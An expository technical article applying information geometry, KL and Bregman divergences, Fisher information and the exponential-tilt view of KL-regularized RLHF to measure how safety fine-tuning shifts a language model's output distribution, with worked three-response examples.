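# Geometric views of what safety fine-tuning changes in a language model's output distribution

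## What does safety fine-tuning change, and where can the change be measured?

Safety fine-tuning is additional training meant to make a language model decline dangerous requests or answer them only in part. It usually leaves harmful answers possible but makes them less probable and refusals more probable. Researchers have tried to describe this shift in the model's output distribution geometrically, by measuring how far the distribution moves, in which direction, and how many independent directions the movement uses. They use information geometry, which treats families of probability distributions as curved surfaces, and the theory of Bregman divergences, which are distance-like measures built from convex functions.

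### From next-token scores to whole responses

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Before each new token it computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits u₁, u₂, … into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

P(token i) = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities as they were, so only the differences between logits carry information.

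A whole response gets its probability by multiplication. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training methods described below, gives the standard formula for a sequence of tokens. For a response y to a prompt x it reads:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If three successive tokens have probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the three-token response has probability 0.36, the product of these. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so small changes to each token add up. If training raises the log-probability of every token in a 200-token refusal by 0.05, each token becomes about 5% more likely. The log-probability of the whole refusal then rises by 10, and its probability rises by a factor of about 22,000.

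A model's output distribution assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. There are too many responses to list, so researchers sample from the distribution, examine its probabilities token by token, or group the responses into a few categories.

### What each stage of training does

In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, mostly from the web. The resulting base model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Lambert gave Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta, an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model named George W. Bush and then continued with governors, senators and calendar facts. Tülu 3 405B, built from the same base with much further training, answered in two sentences and stopped.

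Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective but trains the model on prompts paired with responses worth imitating. Only the response tokens count towards the loss. For safety, some pairs consist of a harmful request and a refusal. SFT raises the probability of the response tokens, and the probabilities of other tokens fall only because probabilities must sum to one.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) evaluates whole responses and also supplies negative examples. People compare pairs of responses, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their preferences. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then makes the language model more likely to produce responses that score well and less likely to produce those that score badly. A penalty proportional to the KL divergence, defined below, discourages the model from moving far from a reference model, usually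 the SFT model that this stage started from.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. For each pair of chosen and rejected responses, it computes how far each response's log-probability has moved from its value under the reference model, then widens the gap between the two changes. The loss depends only on this gap, so, as Lambert points out, both probabilities can fall as long as the rejected one falls further, and the lost probability may then go to responses that appear in no training pair.

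Large developers combine these stages. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the procedure OpenAI used for GPT-5. The model first went through SFT on examples of three kinds of response: a direct answer, a partial answer without operational detail, or a refusal that offers alternatives. Reinforcement learning followed, with a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. Training procedures have since grown longer, and for some 2026 models they end by merging about ten specialised models into one. Researchers therefore have to choose which model counts as "before" safety training. Comparing a finished assistant with its pre-trained base measures the safety training together with everything else that made the base into an assistant.

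### KL divergence on a three-response example

In an invented example, a reference model given one harmful prompt refuses with probability 0.20, partly answers with probability 0.30 and complies with probability 0.50. After safety training, these probabilities are 0.80, 0.16 and 0.04.

KL divergence is the average log-ratio between two distributions:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) ln [p(y) / q(y)]

The average is over responses drawn from p, the distribution named first. In the table, p is the safety-trained model and q is the reference model. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

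| Response | q | p | ln(p/q) | p · ln(p/q) | q · ln(q/p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 0.20 | 0.80 | +1.39 | +1.11 | −0.28 |
| Half-answers | 0.30 | 0.16 | −0.63 | −0.10 | +0.19 |
| Complies | 0.50 | 0.04 | −2.53 | −0.10 | +1.26 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | | **0.91** | **1.17** |

The KL divergence from the trained model to the reference model is 0.91 nats, and all of the positive part comes from refusals, which are now four times as probable. The divergence from the reference model to the trained model is 1.17 nats, and its largest term comes from compliance, which made up half of the reference model's output and has almost vanished. The usual RLHF penalty is the trained-to-reference divergence. It grows when the trained model puts weight on responses that were improbable under the reference model, but it grows little when the trained model stops producing responses that were common.

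Published KL divergence figures do not all use the same direction. *SAVeR²* (2026) reports the divergence from aligned to base model at each token position, averaged over a set of prompts and responses. *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) reports the mean of the divergences in the two directions, which in the example would be 1.04. Merging differently worded refusals into one kind, as in the example, cannot raise a KL divergence, so 0.91 nats is a lower bound on the divergence between the two full output distributions.

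### Four places to measure the change

Researchers look for the change in response probabilities, logits, weights or internal activations. The alignment delta is the difference between a safety-trained model and its reference model. Each use of the term needs to specify which quantity is compared. For log-probabilities, the delta is ln p(y) − ln q(y), which the fourth column of the table shows. The delta in weights is the safety-trained model's parameters minus the reference model's.

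Of the places to measure the change, next-token probabilities are closest to what a user sees. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) compared these probabilities in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3-8B-Instruct and counted the tokens to which the base model gave a higher probability than the instruct model did. Many were harmless words, so the paper concluded that alignment shifts stylistic preferences across the whole vocabulary as well as suppressing harmful terms. However, the two models come from different releases, so part of the difference may not be due to alignment.

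Logits can change a lot while probabilities barely change. Suppose a second round of training cuts compliance in the example from 0.04 to 0.0004 and the other two responses share the remainder in proportion. The KL divergence from the new model to the old one is only 0.04 nats. If the three responses were single tokens, the logit for compliance would have dropped by about 4.6 relative to the others. The squared distance between the two sets of logits, each centred on zero, would be 14.4, compared with 7.7 for the original safety training, whose KL divergence was 0.91 nats.

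*Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2026) proves that the squared logit distance is always at least twice the KL divergence. Its bound in the other direction requires a minimum probability for every token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, even the most favourable minimum allows the squared logit distance to be more than 23 million times the KL divergence, so this bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

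The basic measure of change in a model's weights is the task vector, which is the weights after fine-tuning minus the weights before it. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2022) introduced the task vector and tested it on GPT-2 Large, a small model by present standards. The original model produced toxic text in 4.8% of samples. Fine-tuning on toxic comments raised the figure to 57%, and subtracting the resulting task vector from the original weights lowered it to 0.8%. A random vector of the same magnitude left it at 4.8%, so a vector's length is a poor guide to its effect. Most directions in weight space hardly change the output distribution, but a few change it drastically. The Fisher information matrix measures how much KL divergence a small step in each direction produces.

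A weight delta also depends on which two models are compared. *LSSF* (2026) defines a "safety vector" as safe weights minus unsafe weights, but obtains the unsafe model by harmful fine-tuning, because that takes far less data than safety alignment. The vector is therefore the weight change from harmful fine-tuning with its sign reversed, which may differ from the change that safety fine-tuning produces.

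Activations are the numbers that a model computes internally while it processes a prompt. They can be completely different in two models with identical outputs. For example, multiplying a model's final activations by any invertible matrix leaves every probability unchanged if the vectors that turn those activations into logits are adjusted to compensate. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) constructs pairs of models whose KL divergence shrinks towards zero even though no linear map relates their final activations. Such an extreme case is unlikely in safety training, which starts from the reference model's weights, but a small KL divergence still doesn't prove that little has changed inside the model.

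Differences in prompt formatting can distort measurements of how alignment changes a model's activations. Nakamura (2026), in *Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly*, recorded activations for 200 harmful requests in three pairs of base and aligned models and counted the components needed to explain 95% of the variation in the differences. Researchers usually give the aligned model chat-formatted prompts and the base model raw text, which yields about 46 components on Llama-3.1-8B. With identical formatting the count falls to 12, so most of the apparent complexity came from the formatting. A component's size was also a poor predictor of its effect. Removing the largest component from the Llama model lowered its refusal rate from 97% to 84%, but the rate was 99% after removing the second largest.

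### Rank, stable rank and LoRA

Any weight change ΔW splits into perpendicular directions, each with a strength called its singular value. The rank of ΔW is the number of singular values above zero. After real training hardly any are exactly zero, so the rank is almost always close to the maximum. Stable rank gives weak directions less weight by dividing the sum of all squared singular values by the largest one squared. A matrix with one singular value of 10 and a hundred of 1 has rank 101 and stable rank 2. *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) explains that the most an update can stretch any input equals its overall size divided by the square root of its stable rank. Of two updates of equal size, the one with the lower stable rank therefore stretches inputs more along its strongest direction.

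Whether a fine-tuning update looks like noise can depend on how its rank is measured. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) counted the singular values of an SFT update above 1% of the largest and got 97% of full rank. Pure noise, taken as the difference between two random initialisations of the same model, scored 99.6%, so the two look alike by this count. But the update's stable rank was 4.5 times lower than that of the noise. The strongest direction held 4.2% of the update's energy (its summed squared singular values), which for a single matrix means a stable rank of about 24, a value that is high or low only relative to a baseline.

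Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits the weight change to a rank r chosen in advance. It freezes the original d × k matrix W and trains two smaller matrices, B (d × r) and A (r × k), whose scaled product is added to W. This reduces the number of trainable values from dk to r(d + k). For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 8, the number falls from 16.8 million to 65,536. *LoRA* (2021) reported up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, and *You Snooze, You Lose* (2026) calls the method a standard for safety alignment. A low-rank weight change need not produce a low-rank change in activations, because the later, nonlinear layers can spread it over many directions.

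There are three questions to answer about the geometry. The first is whether the size, direction or position of the alignment delta predicts which trained safety behaviours a model will lose under later training. We call this loss reversal, whether or not anyone intended it.

A weight delta from a small model cannot simply be added to a large one, because a task vector applies only to models with the same architecture. A delta in log-probabilities is defined on pieces of text, which any language model can score. Does applying that delta to a model of a different size also transfer the safety behaviour?

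Safety edits often have low rank. However, *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found high stable ranks in most layers after full safety fine-tuning, and used LoRA to prevent them. Safety training may therefore work with low-rank updates when a developer imposes them, but not produce them otherwise.

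## What do Bregman divergence and Fisher information add to KL divergence?

KL divergence measures a change in the output distribution with a single number, which is 0.91 nats in the three-response example. We can't tell from this number alone which way the distribution moved, which distributions lie between the two models, or how much of the change went into refusals. Bregman geometry gives every distribution coordinates, which let us define directions, paths and right angles. Fisher information describes this geometry for small changes and relates changes in the weights to changes in the output distribution.

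### KL divergence as the gap above a tangent

The graph of a convex function never falls below any of its tangents. The Bregman divergence of a convex function F is the height of the graph at x above the tangent drawn at y:

B_F(x, y) = F(x) − F(y) − ∇F(y) · (x − y)

For F(x) = x², the gap at x between the graph and its tangent at y is (x − y)², so squared distance is a Bregman divergence. For example, x = 5 and y = 3 give 25 − 9 − 6 × 2 = 4. Most other Bregman divergences are asymmetric, because drawing the tangent at x and measuring the gap at y gives a different value.

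For a softmax distribution, the convex function is the log-partition function, the logarithm of the total by which softmax divides:

A(u) = ln Σᵢ exp(uᵢ)

The log-probability of token i is uᵢ − A(u). The slope of A with respect to one logit is exp(uᵢ) divided by the total, which is that token's probability. Now let p be the softmax of logits u and q the softmax of logits v. The link to KL divergence takes three steps:

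1. The log-ratio for one token is ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) = uᵢ − vᵢ + A(v) − A(u).
2. Averaging over p gives KL(p‖q) = A(v) − A(u) − Σᵢ pᵢ(vᵢ − uᵢ).
3. Since p is the gradient of A at u, the right-hand side is B_A(v, u).

The Bregman divergence reverses the order of the arguments in KL(p‖q). The reference model's logits come first and the trained model's come second, because the tangent touches the graph at the trained model's logits.

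Only differences between logits matter, so the compliance logit in the example can be set to zero in both models. The reference logits are then (−0.92, −0.51, 0), where A is 0.693, and the trained logits are (3.00, 1.39, 0), where A is 3.219. The tangent to A at the trained logits is −0.214 when evaluated at the reference logits. It is 0.907 below A there, and this difference is the KL divergence from the trained model to the reference model. The tangent at the reference logits is 2.045 when evaluated at the trained logits. It is 1.174 below A there, which is the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained model.

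### Two coordinate systems and two midpoints

Each distribution now has two sets of coordinates. The first is its logits, with one fixed at zero, and the second is the gradient of A, which here is the list of probabilities. Each probability is an expected value. The probability of refusal, for example, is the average of a variable that equals 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. KL divergence is also a Bregman divergence in the probability coordinates, with Σ p ln p as the convex function. *k-MLE* (2012) gives both forms, and the second keeps the arguments in their original order, B(p, q).

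A line that is straight in one system usually bends in the other. A straight line in probabilities passes through arithmetic mixtures, (1 − t)q + tp. A straight line in logits passes through geometric mixtures, which are proportional to q^(1−t) × p^t. The midpoints of the example differ accordingly (figures rounded):

| Response | Reference | Arithmetic midpoint | Geometric midpoint | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
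| Refuses | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Half-answers | 0.30 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Complies | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.04 |

The arithmetic midpoint is the output distribution a user would see if a coin toss decided which model answered. Compliance stays fairly common in this distribution because one of the models often complies. The geometric midpoint averages the logits, so a response becomes rare if either model rarely produces it.

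On the geometric path, the probability of half-answers rises from 0.30 to about 0.32 a quarter of the way along, because the probability of compliance falls faster, and then drops to 0.16. A steady change in logits can therefore make a probability rise and then fall. The geometric path matters most for safety training because the optimum of KL-regularized training is a geometric reweighting of the reference model.

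Each midpoint is also the best compromise under one direction of KL divergence. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) prove that the geometric mixture minimises the weighted average divergence from the mixture to the two endpoints, and the arithmetic mixture minimises the weighted average divergence from the endpoints to the mixture. They compare the geometric mixture to a logical AND and the arithmetic mixture to an OR. In one demonstration, they used the captions "a black dog" and "a white dog" as endpoints in MetaCLIP-2, a model that matches images to captions. A picture of a black-and-white dog was far more probable at the geometric midpoint than at either endpoint, while the arithmetic midpoint kept pictures of both black dogs and white dogs probable.

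### Splitting a change at a right angle

In ordinary geometry, Pythagoras' theorem splits the squared distance between two points into two parts that meet at a right angle. KL divergence has a counterpart. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, derives it from a relation between three distributions, which for softmax reads:

KL(p‖q) = KL(p‖r) + KL(r‖q) + (p − r) · (w − v)

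Here w and v are the logits of r and q. The two divergences add up when the last term is zero, which means that a difference in probabilities is at a right angle to a difference in logits. This condition therefore needs both coordinate systems.

Suppose a developer wants the example model to refuse 80% of the time and otherwise to stay as close as possible to the reference model. The closest such distribution, in the sense of the smallest KL(r‖q), is r = (0.80, 0.075, 0.125). It comes from adding 2.77 to the refusal logit and leaving the other two alone, so half-answers and compliance keep their original ratio of 3 to 5. Only the refusal logit differs between r and q, and p and r give refusal the same probability, so the last term vanishes. The divergences are:

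- KL(r‖q) = 0.83 nats, the least that an 80% refusal rate can cost
- KL(p‖r) = 0.08 nats, the cost of turning most of the remaining compliance into half-answers

The terms add up to the total change of 0.91 nats. Another model with the same refusal rate but a much larger second term would have changed in ways that the refusal rate does not explain.

Mathematicians call r the projection of q onto the set of distributions with 80% refusals. Projection also works in the other direction, from an arbitrary distribution onto a restricted family, and Dymetman's identity covers a starting point outside the family. That generality is necessary for language models. For example, Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, computes logits for about 262,000 tokens from a hidden vector of only a few thousand numbers, so its output layer can't produce most next-token distributions. If a distribution it can produce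 has the same expected values as the target, that distribution is the closest of those it can produce, as measured by KL(target‖model).

### Fisher information as the second-order term

Let a small change δ take the logits from u to u + δ, and the distribution from p to p′. By the Bregman formula,

KL(p‖p′) = A(u + δ) − A(u) − p · δ

A Taylor expansion of the first term gives

A(u + δ) = A(u) + p · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + …

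where H is the matrix of second derivatives of A. The constant and first-order terms cancel, which leaves

KL(p‖p′) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

H is the Fisher information matrix for the logits. Its diagonal entries are pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) and its off-diagonal entries are −pᵢpⱼ. KL divergence in the opposite direction has the same second-order term, so the two directions are nearly equal when the change is small.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, point out that δᵀHδ is the variance of the logit changes when tokens are drawn from the model's own distribution. The KL divergence caused by a small change is therefore about half this variance. Adding the same constant to every logit gives zero variance and zero divergence, and a small change to the logit of a very improbable token causes little divergence. Adding 0.1 to the refusal logit of the reference model gives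 a variance of 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.0016, which predicts a divergence of 0.0008 nats. The exact divergence is 0.00082 nats.

Safety training makes much larger changes. For the whole alignment delta in log-probabilities, the same formula gives 1.16 nats at the reference model, which happens to be close to the true divergence of 1.17. At the trained model it gives 0.52 nats, while the true divergence is 0.91. A Fisher estimate of a large change depends on which model the matrix is computed at, and its error can't be determined from the estimate alone.

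Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, cites Chentsov's theorem that Fisher information is, up to an overall scale, the only local measure of distance that stays the same under all transformations that preserve statistical information. Distances between activations can change under these transformations.

### Dual steering in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*

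Park and colleagues used the two coordinate systems to change a model's outputs without retraining it. A language model's final layer takes a hidden vector λ and computes each token's logit as the dot product of λ and the token's fixed unembedding vector γ. The first coordinate system is λ itself. The second is φ(λ), the average of the unembedding vectors weighted by the model's output probabilities, which is also the gradient of the log-partition function with respect to λ.

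Researchers often steer a model by adding a vector to its hidden vector. One source of such vectors is a linear probe, a vector β whose dot product with λ predicts whether the output will have some property, such as being a third-person verb. Euclidean steering adds multiples of β to λ. Park and colleagues object that β belongs to the other coordinate system. To see why, multiply every λ by ten and divide every γ by ten. The outputs stay the same and φ shrinks tenfold. To give the same predictions, β must shrink tenfold as well, so it behaves like φ and unlike λ. Dual steering adds the probe there:

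φ(λₜ) = φ(λ₀) + tβ

The paper proves that dual steering is a projection. Among all hidden vectors with a given probe score, it reaches the one whose distribution has the smallest KL divergence from the original, KL(original‖steered), if a minimum exists. After "He is my", a change from male to female should move probability from "father" to "mother" without changing the probability of "friend". A second result is that dual steering minimises the disturbance to everything other than gender, if the distribution splits cleanly into the choice of gender and everything else.

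The computation takes small steps, because an average of unembedding vectors can't lie outside the region those vectors enclose. Each step solves (C + αI)v = β for v, the direction in which to move λ. C is the covariance of the unembedding vectors under the current distribution, which is the Fisher information matrix for λ. When a few tokens hold nearly all the probability, the vectors barely vary along β under that distribution, and the small constant α keeps the equation solvable. The first steps then spread probability over more tokens before the concept moves.

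The language experiments used Gemma-3-4B with text from C4, a large web collection. They tested four changes, three from a verb's base form to its third-person, "-ing" and past forms, and one from English to French. With MetaCLIP-2, the team changed the colours or shapes of synthetic objects and swapped items in photographs, such as dogs for cats and carrots for broccoli. They built the probes from average differences, in either λ or φ, between examples with and without the target property. To track side effects, they measured the total probability of the relevant word or image pairs, the KL divergence of everything except the target property, and changes in the ranking of alternatives.

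Both methods brought the target property close to certainty, and dual steering generally changed the rest of the distribution less. In one Gemma example, Euclidean steering from "maintain" towards "maintains" temporarily moved much of the probability to unrelated tokens such as "to". In a dog-for-cat test, the top result partway through Euclidean steering was a picture containing both animals. But with probes built from differences in λ, Euclidean steering also kept the off-target KL divergence low for several concepts, though the ranking of alternatives could still shift considerably.

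The optimality proof assumes that every hidden vector with the same probe score has the same probability of showing the property. Park and colleagues found that this did not strictly hold, because the property was typically less probable along dual steering paths than in natural text with the same probe score. The experiments also cover only the final layer, and they use grammatical endings and object colours, which come in neat pairs. Refusals and compliant answers are long texts that don't match word for word. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026), a related project that worked with simple concepts such as weekdays, also leaves refusals to future work.

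### Carrying the metric back through the network

The Fisher matrix H at the output can also measure changes made earlier in the model. If a small change dx in an activation or a weight changes the logits by J dx, where J is the matrix of derivatives, then the KL divergence is about ½ dxᵀ(JᵀHJ)dx. The matrix JᵀHJ is the pullback of H. Under it, two changes dx of different sizes have the same length if they change the next-token probabilities equally.

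The prediction is very accurate for small changes in activations. Picozzi compared predicted and measured KL divergence in 99 tests on 11 models with 125 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The ratio of measured to predicted KL divergence had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224, with no fitted scale.

Leaving out the derivatives J can increase off-target changes. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied Park and colleagues' output-layer matrix unchanged at earlier layers and compared it with the pullback on the same three verb endings. On GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-8B, the unchanged matrix caused 1.35 to 3.56 times as much off-target KL divergence as the pullback at the median. On Llama-3-8B, it reached too few of the target probabilities for a firm comparison. In the deepest layers tested on the two 8B models, the pullback no longer did significantly better than Euclidean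 steering.

*FishBack* also measured how unevenly activation directions affect the output. In GPT-2 Small, the pullback matrix's effective rank, a count of directions that discounts weak ones, was 2% to 17% of the 768 available dimensions. In the 8B models it was about three to six out of 4,096, although the approximation retained only 50 directions. These counts describe the output's sensitivity to activations at a single token position, so they do not by themselves imply that safety training changes only a few directions.

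For weights, x is the full list of parameters, and the matrix is an average over prompts and token positions. Martens (2014), in *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method*, defines it equivalently as the covariance of the gradient of the log-probability, with outputs drawn from the model itself. Researchers often use outputs from the training data instead because that takes less compute, but Martens shows that this "empirical Fisher" is a much poorer guide to curvature. Two studies that report Fisher information may therefore have computed different matrices. The matrix also depends on the choice of prompts. A weight change can barely affect the model's outputs on ordinary text but strongly affect its responses to harmful requests, and a Fisher matrix averaged over ordinary text would give that change a size close to zero.

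Whole responses are more complicated because a changed early token leads to different later text. Entesari and colleagues write the KL divergence of a response as a sum of one term per token, each averaged over the beginnings that the changed model would produce. For steering vectors added just before the output layer, they prove that ignoring the change in those beginnings when computing the gradient causes an error that shrinks with the square of the steering vector's size. The proof applies to responses of a fixed length and gives no guarantee for large changes.

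### Where a transformer's weights fall outside the geometry

The Bregman formula holds exactly for any two softmax distributions over the same vocabulary, however far apart they are, if the coordinates are logits. In the lower-dimensional coordinates λ, it also requires the unembedding vectors to stay fixed. Fine-tuning that updates those vectors changes the distribution a given λ represents, so comparing the original and fine-tuned models then requires logits.

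Weights are not coordinates of this kind, because the logits depend on them through many nonlinear layers. A straight line between two sets of weights generally follows neither the arithmetic nor the geometric path between their output distributions. The pullback describes only the region near the start of that line, and Martens notes that the geometric interpretation breaks down unless steps are arbitrarily small. The pullback also requires the output distribution to depend smoothly on the weights. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few selected subnetworks, violate this condition wherever a small change in the weights alters which subnetworks are selected.

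Different weights can also produce exactly the same outputs. An attention head compares tokens using the product of a query matrix and a key matrix. *Symmetries and Singularities* (Varadarajan, More et al., 2026) shows that, for a head of width k, multiplying one of these by any invertible k × k matrix and the other by the matching inverse transpose leaves every output unchanged. For a head of width 128, this gives 16,384 independent directions in which the Fisher information is zero. The value and output matrices have the same redundancy. Many recent models rotate queries and keys according to their position, which removes most of the query–key redundancy but not the value–output redundancy. Two fine-tuned models can therefore have different task vectors but identical output distributions.

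Moving a model's weights in a direction with zero Fisher information can still change its output distribution. Suppose a logit includes the term ab, where the weights a and b are both zero. Its derivatives with respect to a and b are zero, and so is the Fisher information. Raising both weights to 2 raises the logit by 4, which multiplies the odds of a response by about 55. *Dead Directions* (2026) describes such points as a gap in information geometry, whose main constructions need a metric without zero directions. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (2026) explains that a zero direction rules out only a first-order effect on the distribution. A Fisher-based prediction that later training will preserve a safety behaviour can therefore fail for large steps, even if every entry of the matrix is correct.

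## What does KL-regularized training do to the output distribution?

RLHF and DPO share an objective: a high reward at a small KL divergence from the reference model. For a single prompt, with q again the reference model and p the model in training, the quantity to maximise is

J(p) = Σ p(y) r(y) − β KL(p‖q)

The reward r(y) scores a response, and the positive constant β is the penalty per nat of divergence. If we could choose any distribution p, without having to find weights that produce it, exactly one would maximize J, and it would be an exponential tilt of the reference model.

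### The optimum as an exponential tilt

Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives the optimum with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which keeps the probabilities summing to one:

1. At the maximum, the derivative of J with respect to each p(y) equals λ, so r(y) − β ln [p(y)/q(y)] − β = λ.
2. Solving for the log-ratio gives ln [p(y)/q(y)] = r(y)/β minus a constant that is the same for every response.
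3. Exponentiating, and choosing the constant so that the probabilities sum to one, gives

p\*(y) = q(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ q(y) exp(r(y)/β)

The trained model in the three-response example is a tilt of this kind. It follows from a reward of 1 for refusing, 0 for half-answering and −1 for complying, with β = 0.5:

| Response | q | Reward | exp(r/β) | Product | p\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
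| Refuses | 0.20 | 1 | 7.39 | 1.478 | 0.80 |
| Half-answers | 0.30 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.300 | 0.16 |
| Complies | 0.50 | −1 | 0.14 | 0.068 | 0.04 |
| Sum | 1.00 | | | Z = 1.845 | 1.00 |

The alignment delta in log-probabilities is r(y)/β − ln Z, which is the reward rescaled and shifted by a constant. In logit coordinates, ideal training moves the model in a straight line in the direction of the reward.

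*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proves that any distribution p falls short of the maximum of J by exactly β KL(p‖p\*), so maximising J is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the model to the tilt p\*. The untrained reference model falls short by 0.61. A model that always refuses earns the highest possible reward but incurs a penalty of 0.80 for its divergence from the reference model, and it falls short by 0.11.

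### Reward as evidence

The formula for p\* has the form of Bayes' rule, in which a prior times the evidence, once normalised, gives a posterior. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior and exp(r/β) as the evidence. It argues that the KL penalty changes the problem being solved, whereas many people at the time saw the penalty as a practical fix for degenerate text. Without the penalty, the optimal model puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. With the penalty, the optimum is a full distribution, which training approximates. Developers can then fail in two separate ways, by specifying the wrong target or by approximating the right one badly.

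With finite rewards, every response that the reference model could give keeps a nonzero probability, because the tilt multiplies its original probability by the exponential of a finite number, which is always positive. In the example, reducing the probability of compliance to one in a million would require lowering its reward from −1 to about −6.3. Korbak and colleagues point out that a strict ban needs a different target distribution, which gives every forbidden response probability zero and keeps the others in their original proportions.

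A positive probability can still be negligible. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from the formula that a KL penalty prevents a model from collapsing onto a few responses. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from it. Both conclusions are correct, but only the second describes what a user would see. With β = 0.001, which the 2026 paper gives as an example of weak regularization, a reward difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward response over the other by about 22,000.

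GX-Chen and colleagues also show that two responses with equal rewards keep the relative odds they had under the reference model, whatever β is. If a reward model gives a disguised harmful answer the same score as a harmless one, stronger optimization does not make the harmful answer less likely relative to the harmless one.

Fan extends the Bayesian reading to other kinds of training. An ideal in-context learner, which learns a task from examples in its prompt without changing its weights, predicts with the Bayesian posterior given those examples. SFT finds the model closest to a target distribution, as measured by KL(target‖model). If the training data are the reference model's own responses, each weighted by exp(r/β), the target is the tilt. Reinforcement learning minimises KL(model‖target) instead. The two procedures agree if the model can represent the tilt exactly, but otherwise they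 generally produce different models.

In Fan's experiments on Qwen3 models, methods with equally fine-grained learning signals made almost the same updates when the reference model often produced good responses. Their updates diverged when it seldom did, because reweighting can't amplify a response that was never sampled. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) approximates the tilt without training by reweighting a set of 8,192 sampled responses per prompt. A refusal with a probability of one in 100,000 would appear in only about 8% of such sets.

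### The path that β traces

Varying β in the example gives a family of models (figures rounded):

| β | Refuses | Half-answers | Complies | Average reward | KL from reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ (reference) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.30 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.001 | 0.97 | 1.47 |

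These models lie on the geometric path from the reference model through the trained model. Doubling β halves the shift in every log-ratio, so β = 1 gives the geometric midpoint between the two, and β = 0.25 lies beyond the trained model. As β falls, a response gains probability as long as its reward is above the average under the current model. Half-answers, whose reward is 0, stop gaining probability at a β of about 2.2.

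The tilt also has an exact inverse. Multiplying p\*(y) by exp(−r(y)/β) and renormalising returns the reference distribution, with every harmful answer at its original probability. In this sense, safety training with a KL penalty erases nothing from the output distribution. But later training can change these probabilities only by changing the model's weights, so we can't infer from the exact inverse how easily later training would reverse the tilt.

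Korbak and colleagues listed one regularity that their account did not explain. In RLHF experiments at Anthropic, the average reward had grown roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence. The Fisher approximation gives this relation for small tilts. If σ is the standard deviation of the reward under the reference model, then the reward rises by about σ²/β and the KL divergence is about σ²/(2β²), so

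reward gain ≈ σ √(2 KL)

When rewards are normally distributed under the reference model, the relation is exact for a tilt of any size. In the example, where σ is 0.78, it predicts a gain of 1.06 at β = 0.5, which matches the true gain. At β = 0.25 it predicts 1.34, while the true gain is 1.27.

### How other behaviours shift

A reward can change behaviours that it does not score. Suppose 90% of refusals, 50% of half-answers and 10% of compliant answers contain an apology. The reference model then apologises in 38% of its responses and the trained model in 81%, even though the reward does not depend on whether a response contains an apology.

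Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, give an exact formula for such shifts. They define β as the inverse of the β used here. In the present notation, for any measurable behaviour g(y):

average of g under p\* − average of g under q = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is over the reference model's responses. For apologies it is 0.785, and dividing by 1.845 gives the rise of 0.43. Training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, before training, responses that show it tend to have higher exponential weights. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the shift is also proportional to the probability that it is present times the probability that it is absent. Training therefore tends to have little effect on a behaviour that the reference model almost always or almost never shows.

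When β is large, the covariance with the reward itself, divided by β, approximates the shift well. For strong tilts, this approximation can have the wrong sign. At β = 0.5, for example, it predicts that half-answers will become more common by 0.18, but they become rarer by 0.14. Shapira and colleagues similarly warn that a few responses with extreme rewards can reverse the direction of a shift as optimization gets stronger.

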